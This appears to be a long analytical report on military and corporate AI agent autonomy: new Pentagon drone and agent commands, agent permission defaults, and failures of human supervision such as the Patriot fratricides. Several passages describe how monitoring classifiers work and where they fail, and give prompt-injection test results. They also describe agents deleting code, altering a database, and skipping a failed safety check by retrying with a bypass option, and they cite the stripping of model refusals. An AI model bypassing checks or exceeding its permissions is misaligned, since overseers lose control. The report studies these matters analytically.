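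A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth also announced new occupational specialties in each military department so that people can make a career in autonomous warfare. In Rosen's theory, such a career path matters more than the headquarters, and the January memo did not include one.

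The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to unite scattered efforts, but several related headquarters are forming before it exists. In April, U.S. Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America and the Caribbean, set up its own command with the same name (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The day after Hegseth's speech, the army ordered the creation of its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, 2026). The other services will follow, since each must form a component of the planned command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

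West and Strasiser set the timetable in a one-page memo dated 30 November, which Vincent obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They gave themselves until 4 December to send guidance to the force and instruct the services on careers in robotics. They plan to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command should reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can begin work, by 1 October 2027.

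A new combatant command needs legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate existing powers. This would let the command start on time, but a later secretary could take the powers back just as easily.

Senators had already proposed something similar. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill "permitting the establishment" of a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the provision as a mandate, but Senator Tim Kaine, who supported it, called it "permissive, not mandatory". The command would be responsible for raising forces, joint training and developing doctrine, so its first staff would write much of the doctrine for American drones, including any limits it contains. The approved mission of Hegseth's command,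 as Vincent quotes it, concerns building cheap unmanned systems quickly and sustaining them in combat, and does not mention limits.

Money is another obstacle. The Pentagon asked for nearly $55 billion in 2027 for its existing group on autonomous systems, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). More than $53 billion of that depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. House appropriators backed only the $1 billion in the regular budget request. The start-up money for the new command also depends on a reconciliation bill, whose passage was in doubt in late October (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill,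 2027* that progress on drones requires steady funding increases, not one-time money alone.

### Should drones have their own organization?

Supporters of a separate command point to Ukraine, which created a drone service in 2024. A Senate staff member told reporters that a four-star command would help the armed forces move quickly and would hand responsibility for raising drone units to the services "sometime in the future". The command would also have its own authority to test equipment and limited authority to buy it. Moffett's Bureau of Aeronautics, which controlled its own funds, is a good precedent.

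The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) makes the opposing case. The association, which supports the air force, wants the people who design crewed aircraft, submarines and armoured vehicles to design the drones that will fight beside them. It quotes David Deptula, a retired air force general, who argues that armed forces should organize around objectives and campaigns instead of "categories of hardware". He expects that making commanders get drones from a separate organization would cause disputes over priorities and targets that an enemy could exploit.

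Organization theory predicts that an air force association would oppose a new competitor to aircraft. The argument is also a little awkward for airmen, because their predecessors won a separate service for one category of hardware. Airmen could reply that the air is a distinct place to fight, whereas drones operate everywhere, and the Senate staff agree that drones are "not a new domain".

Britain's separate tank corps and its RAF-controlled carrier aircraft still support much of Deptula's argument. The Senate bill comes close to repeating the RAF arrangement, which held back the carriers. A clause quoted in the association's letter gives the commander authority over "all functions" relating to robotic systems, including their use through other commands. The services' own component commands may reduce this risk if they can buy and modify drones themselves.

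The promised handover is less reassuring because organizations rarely volunteer to give up work, and by the time it is due, the command will have a budget and a generation of officers whose careers depend on it. Congress could set a date for the handover now, while few people have anything to lose from it.

Work on software agents is more spread out than work on drones. The Chief Digital and AI Office runs Agent Network with existing regional commands, and other offices are building their own agents. The command proposed in the Senate would exclude autonomous cyber operations, according to Nichols. This is roughly what Ding and Dafoe's comparison with electricity would predict, because agents have too many uses for one headquarters to manage, while drones are specific enough.

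### From staff work to targets

Many military agents help staff gather information, draft plans and compare them. The U.S. Army is prototyping AI for this work in its new command network, with the goal of "human decisions at machine speed" (*Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*).

The research system COA-GPT helps staff plan possible courses of action. Its developers test it regularly with soldiers and have found it hard to convey what a commander wants when several people and machines share the planning. They now let leaders sketch on a shared map instead of relying on written instructions, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

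Targeting is further along. Project Maven, which began with drone video, has grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines data from many sources on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains how it works. The version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects a box, sees which aircraft or guns could strike the target, and compares them on measures such as how long each would take.

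Agent Network, which the department announced in June 2026, adds agents to this process. The agents continuously monitor intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are taking part. Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and Lumbra, a smaller company, supplies technology for coordinating the agents.

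The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. But the agents choose which events to bring to a commander's attention and which options to show. A person using Maven could already miss a target that the software had not boxed, and a commander using Agent Network may also never learn of a course of action that the agents left out. A useful evaluation would therefore count what the agents failed to report as well as errors in what they reported.

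The department promises rigorous testing but published no results with the announcement. According to an often-repeated comparison from the army's XVIII Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that took some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is an impressive saving in staff, but the comparison does not include the share of targets that were wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for similar gains in ammunition supply and in planning air sorties, which now follows a 72-hour cycle. It concluded that AI could make both faster with fewer people. These are projections from case studies, and CSET warns that both uses would bring new risks.

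Outside experts disagree about how well such agents can work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This is a weak objection to agents, because an agent can work through many steps and hand a difficult calculation to ordinary software. False or missing data is a more practical problem, because an enemy will try to plant false information and hide what is true.

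In the same article, a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network gave a more serious warning. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Governing all of them will be nearly impossible, according to the article. An organization also cannot tell which permissions to revoke if it does not know which agents it has.

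Some analysts want to go further and redesign headquarters around agents. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the present staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow and too vulnerable to Chinese missiles and cyberattacks. It recommends smaller staffs that rely on AI. The vulnerability is real, but cutting the staff first would remove the people who could take over if the agents failed. When a digital system did not work in the 2017 Australian exercise, officers could ignore it because they still knew another way to do the job.

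Educating officers may be a safer place to start. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) ranks this as the most important change, ahead of computing power and cyber defences. Officers would learn how agents work by building them in class and use them in war games. This would be close to what the US Navy did at Newport, if the agents in the games failed as often as real ones do.

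### Tool, subordinate or weapon?

The department describes Agent Network as a set of tools, but Nichols, an air force cyber officer, argued in August 2026 that officers should treat agents as subordinates instead. A unit in combat may lose contact with its headquarters, and its agents would then have to carry on by themselves. Mission command already prepares human subordinates for this.

Nichols would still hold the commander who fielded an agent fully responsible for it, including for instructions that agents gave to other agents and that no human wrote.

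Nichols would certify agents task by task, as armies do with soldiers, and cites test results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. These results support certification, but they are also a good reason to doubt the comparison between agents and subordinates. A commander can assume that a captain who can plan a raid can also read a map, but an agent's success at a hard task is poor evidence that it can do an easier one.

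Agents can also fail together, because a thousand of them may share the same model and the same hidden flaw. By contrast, Nichols points out, one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others. The usual remedy for a shared flaw is a recall, as it is for equipment.

Nichols also wants units to control the models they use. Units may be unable to reach a supplier's data centre during a war, and they can lose access to a model even before a war starts because of a policy or contract dispute, as happened this year when the government ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. Smaller models that run on a unit's own computers would avoid these problems. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes one such product, WarClaw, whose makers had former military operators train it on military tasks.

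This independence would change who sets the limits on what a model will do. Developers now train models to refuse some requests. Nichols removes these refusals from the hobby project's models and suggests that military engineers could do the same, then train the models on the law of war. Officials would test each model before a unit received it, and again after any retraining. Nichols acknowledges that removing refusals can change other behaviour. Limits that developers now build into the model would depend instead on the testers, and on commanders asking them to test again after every retraining.

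Nichols proposes a one-year trial in which about six officers would each get an agent unit. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the agents. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They would record model versions, orders and every human intervention. The design is good because the trial is small enough to stop and would produce the evidence that Agent Network lacks. It would work just as well if everyone kept calling agents tools. The US Army officially regards its mine-detecting dogs as tools, yet it gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

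A third option is to treat some agents as weapons. US policy on autonomous weapons mainly concerns systems such as missiles and drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the policy should also cover software that directs these systems, and any military agent whose actions can lead to a death. The policy could then apply to Agent Network, even though a person approves each strike. This category would have more practical effect than the other two, because an agent classed as a weapon would have to pass the reviews required for weapons.

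### China, Ukraine, Britain and NATO

Other armed forces face the same choices, with varying degrees of control over the technology. China's strategy of military-civil fusion leaves little distinction between private and government organizations, and its armed forces can use whatever either develops. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024) lists support for commanders' decisions among the resulting projects. Some American and European companies have refused military work, but a Chinese company would find it hard to do so.

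Ukraine buys from a large number of small drone makers, many founded during the war, and developed its own battle-management system, Delta. Britain and NATO rely more on American suppliers. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025, and Britain agreed a partnership with the company the same year. Herzog and Kunertova note that the United States spends several times more on emerging technology than all of Europe. European forces may therefore adopt American methods along with American software, without deciding to. If there is a dispute over how they may use the software, they also depend on a foreign government as well as a foreign company.

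Ukraine gets by far the fastest feedback. Its units find out within days whether a change to a drone works against Russian jamming. Units that record confirmed hits on video also earn points they can exchange for new equipment. This resembles Hegseth's plan to let usage guide funding, but a confirmed hit is much better evidence that a tool works than a login is. However, crews may neglect useful work that earns few points, such as scouting.

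Britain learns mainly from exercises and from helping Ukraine. In 2025 its army tested ASGARD, a system that links sensors to weapons to speed up targeting, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. NATO opened a centre in Poland the same year to study lessons from Ukraine with Ukrainian officers. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it depends on exercises, simulations and other countries' experience. Nichols writes that China's armed forces are testing whether AI can replace commanders whom the country's leader no longer trusts. If so, leaders would have an obvious reason to doubt reports that the AI does not work, because the officers best placed to make them would be the ones it might replace.

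Britain has put the most in writing about safety. It published a defence AI strategy in 2022, and a 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, makes named senior people responsible for AI risks. NATO members agreed on principles of responsible use in 2021, including that people should be able to trace what an AI system did and switch it off. NATO can set standards, but each member runs its own forces and must turn the principles into orders. China says it is preparing for "intelligentized" warfare, but the operational doctrine it adopted in 2020 is not public. Ukraine's most important formal decision was to create a separate drone branch, and its tactics change too fast for a manual to stay current.

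Ukraine's experience is valuable but hard for the United States to copy. Ukraine fights one enemy along one front, mostly from its own territory, and learns quickly when something has failed. The United States has to prepare for several possible wars, and its Senate appropriators complain that lessons from modern battlefields reach American training and doctrine slowly and incompletely. A separate drone command would copy Ukraine's organization, but the United States would still lack the daily combat that helps Ukraine find and correct its mistakes.

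## How are companies deciding how much AI agents may do alone?

Companies usually learn of an AI agent's failures sooner than a peacetime army learns of flaws in its doctrine. In 2025 and 2026, they let agents, especially coding agents, do more and more work before a person checked it. Suppliers made much of that decision for their customers by changing the agents' default settings.

### Reach, approval, blame and the off switch

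A company deploying an AI agent has to decide which systems the agent can reach, which actions need approval, who answers for its errors and who can stop it. OpenAI (2026) describes its choices for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can change only certain files. It can contact websites on an approved list but not those on a blocked list, and it needs approval for any others. Administrators control the most important settings, which engineers cannot override.

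Codex mostly works without approval inside the sandbox. Outside it, some harmless commands, such as listing proposed code changes, also run without approval, while others need it. OpenAI logs what the user requested, what the agent did and who or what approved it. When security software raises an alarm about Codex, a second AI agent reads those logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

Responsibility for errors is harder to specify in a setting. Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for everything behind its ready-made Copilot assistant, but shares it with customers who build their own systems on its Azure AI platform. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, its internal standard now has separate chapters for those who develop AI and those who deploy it. These arrangements divide the work of running a system safely but don't settle who pays for a mistake.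 In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to pay. Companies that deploy agents should likewise expect to be held responsible for their agents' mistakes.

Stopping an agent is fairly easy if someone is watching. The user can interrupt it, and an administrator can usually switch it off for everyone. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that Cowork, an agent for office work, is on by default and that the owner of a company's account can disable it.

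### Claude Code stops asking

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Some were so tired of them that they turned off all the checks. Anthropic's staff had seen the agent delete shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and try to alter a live database.

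Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in March 2026, which users had to switch on. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review, because users can easily undo such edits. A second AI model, the classifier, checks riskier actions before they run. It starts with a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reviews flagged actions more slowly. In tests on real work, the first step flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second cut the share wrongly blocked to 0.4%. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

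The classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in a test on 52 real cases. It usually rated the missed actions as dangerous, but wrongly treated them as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. Anthropic warned that auto mode could not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

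OpenAI made a similar change in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and approved all but seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three. Under manual approval, it would have interrupted someone 720 times. The reviewing agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so this arrangement is only as safe as the sandbox's limits.

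On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. The main experiment used 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the researchers were measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands:

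| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers' approval to auto mode would therefore have stopped only six more commands. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less at stake than engineers working on their own company's code, so their refusal rate may underestimate the rate in real work. But the gap is very large, and real users approved 97% of requests.

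Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% included serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step.

A third test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks also rarely succeeded (0.09% of the time) against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off. The results are good evidence that the models resist such attacks, but they provide little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

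Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval does not work, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation. A program's test instructions might, for example, include installing a malicious package that steals data. Willison doubts that any classifier could reliably catch this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. A company that limits agents' access in this way relies less on a person or a machine spotting a bad request.

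### What happened to the old rule

Many users had stopped approving each step before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Auto mode ignores the broadest of those standing rules, so it tightened supervision for people who had stopped checking, but it also loosened supervision for people who read each request carefully, unless they opt out. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the software does not detect which users have read that advice.

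People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve something larger. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some probably rejected a plan because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger, but they had evidently read it.

### How much freedom people give agents

The best public data on supervision comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching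 and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction.

The agent's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so people were probably becoming more willing to let the agent work alone.

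Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 73% is an upper bound. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Supervising each step is harder when an agent takes hundreds of them, but such an agent also has more chances to go wrong.

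*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 deployed agents and rates their autonomy on five levels, from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only observes. According to the Index's website, agents for businesses operate at levels 1 to 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. A manager who watches a careful demonstration may therefore be approving an agent that will later run with much less supervision.

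### Trials and reorganized work

As with GenAI.mil, heavy use of agents does not show that a company has reorganized around them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. Cowork has spread agents beyond programmers. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, most Cowork use comes from outside engineering teams.

Some companies have moved human review to the end of the agents' work. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review finished code changes in the morning. A team at Adobe has agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries before engineers see them. These examples come from Anthropic's announcement of the new default and don't include figures on errors that reached customers.

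*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some OpenAI teams had reorganized in a small way by dropping their office hours, the set times when colleagues could bring them questions. But people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured this work again in October. The company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model. They failed at about 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A single permission level for the whole company would be too strict for the first kind of task or too loose for the second. Managers also need to consider the consequences of a failure, because a failed monitoring task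 that nobody notices may do more harm than broken code that a test catches.

### Defaults and shared standards

Anthropic announced the new Claude Code default on 7 August and a week later began applying it to users on the affected plans who had not chosen another setting. Their employers did not have to write any policy. In late October, Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other apps on the same plans. A vendor's default can spread a practice faster than firms could copy it from each other.

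Large companies had more time to decide. Auto mode remained optional on enterprise plans in August, and in October Anthropic still promised to email administrators before changing their default. Cowork tasks on those plans still mostly start with manual approval. But even large companies can choose only from the settings a supplier offers. Codex used to have a setting that required approval for every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI removed it on 20 August, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026). A company whose rules relied on that setting had to rewrite them or stay on an old version.

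Technical standards spread norms less visibly. The Model Context Protocol is a shared standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Codex supported its latest version within days of it becoming final on 28 July (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). The standard lets the maker of a connection label a tool as read-only, meaning that it cannot change anything. By default, Cowork users must approve a connected tool for each task unless it has that label. Most connections that companies build for themselves lack the label, so their staff have to approve even harmless searches. A programmer who connects an agent to the expenses system may decide how often hundreds of colleagues click "approve", and a wrong label could remove a check that managers thought they had.

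Standards can also help companies supervise agents. Codex and Cowork can both export their activity in OpenTelemetry, a common format for software logs, so a security team can watch agents from rival suppliers in one place.

Customers have little evidence for judging the defaults they receive. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published formal safety documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but customers cannot use unpublished results to make decisions.

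### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft wants to build part of the limit into the model itself. On 14 September, it released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which is 37 pages long (Revell (2026), *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft covers only Microsoft's in-house MAI models (Gibson (2026), *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*), not the other developers' models that Microsoft also offers. Microsoft asked for public comments on the draft, which bans certain actions outright (Woollacott (2026), *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

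Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if completing it would require working around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027.

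Such a rule would have to prevent cases like one in Anthropic's incident log, in which an agent tried to release software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode is meant to block this from outside the model. Microsoft's code would require the model itself not to try it, which would also help where a customer has turned off the outside checks. But Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers train the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Microsoft will have to reward its models during training for stopping in such cases, and nobody can know how reliably a model will follow the ranking until Microsoft has trained and tested one.

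### Promises that cost something

Developers also make rules for themselves, but competition makes it hard to keep those that put them at a disadvantage. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

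This argument has some force, since a pause by one company would not stop its competitors. But any leading developer could use it, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. A promise to stop also matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, which is when this argument is most tempting. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

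Anthropic's competitors feel the same pressure. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies. Kahn notes that on the same weekend, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a smaller commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The wait should give staff some time to find problems before the model helps build its successor. It also disrupts research little. If a new model arrived every three months, researchers would go without the latest one for about 15% of the time, and they could use the previous one meanwhile. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a legal requirement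 for all leading developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that, which gives some idea of how long it thinks it can wait if other developers don't.

Amodei also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their estimate excludes the 14-day wait.

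The 14-day wait is specific enough that Anthropic's staff can tell when someone breaks it. Outsiders cannot easily tell when researchers start using an unreleased model, or whether the company has classed a model as frontier. Amodei's proposed law would put outside evaluators inside the laboratories, where they could check.

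## Does human supervision written into doctrine work in practice?

Many safety norms for AI depend on a person checking what a machine proposes. This works only if the person has the time, information and skill to reject a bad proposal, and an organization can follow a rule requiring this check without providing any of them. The US Army learned this in 2003, when its Patriot air defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft under the supervision of trained crews.

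### Two modes, three deaths

The Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the army's air defences. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary aircraft, so the army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage every step. The army then reduced the crews' training and experience.

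On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the official inquiry. The Tornado's descent fitted the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's identification equipment did not respond to the battery's signal, probably because its power supply had failed without warning the airmen. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification check. Its crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

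Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker then found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died. The check had added a human decision, but the officer either did not know or did not remember that readying the launchers would allow them to fire automatically.

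The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If a system mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it will raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, nearly a third of the total. The army had trained crews to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack but not for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

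### A supervisor on paper

The crew had the authority to hold fire, but their training and the information they had gave them very little reason to use it. The British inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

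US rules had long required "positive human control" over such systems. According to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He had warned the army about this in a 1992 paper, without success. After the accidents, a specialist on the army's investigating team told him he had predicted everything that happened.

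Better training would not have solved every problem. The Patriot inquiry criticized the computer's criteria as well as the training, and *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the Patriot accidents to the way armed forces develop and buy software. It also examines the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. An organization that blames only its operators may add another supervisor to a system that nobody could supervise well.

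### Cadets and the public

Researchers have used experiments to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They also study its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge features such as the wing tips and tail. Most then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may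 therefore make people trust it more than having none. These figures measure AI's influence better than they measure bias, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, examined good and bad advice separately. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. These figures adjust for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Describing the adviser as extensively tested nearly doubled how often cadets changed their answers but made almost no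 difference to the public.

Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the public had taken the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

The two groups hardly differed on algorithm aversion, which the researchers report in 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These figures count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, apparently including people who were already right, so they do not show that either group rejected good advice nearly half the time. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, which matter more with agents and occur when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

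### After the agent has chosen

An agent makes many choices before anyone sees its proposal. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes a hypothetical commander who thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks an agent to work out which. The agent decides which sensors to use and which readings to trust. If radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera shows one at 38, the agent may treat them as the same truck. It may then pick a truck because several cameras caught a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. The commander can reject that answer, but if the two speeds came from different trucks, the agent has already counted two trucks as one.

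Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use agents based on language models to combine battlefield data or manage battles when lives are at stake. This probably goes too far, because commanders have always relied on staff to decide which reports to pass on. However, a commander can question an analyst and learn over months how far to trust them. An agent can also explain itself, but its explanation may not match how it reached its answer. A record of the sources it used and discarded would be more reliable, but someone would need time to read it.

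Finished work can also look convincing when it is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round. Across both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed a defect.

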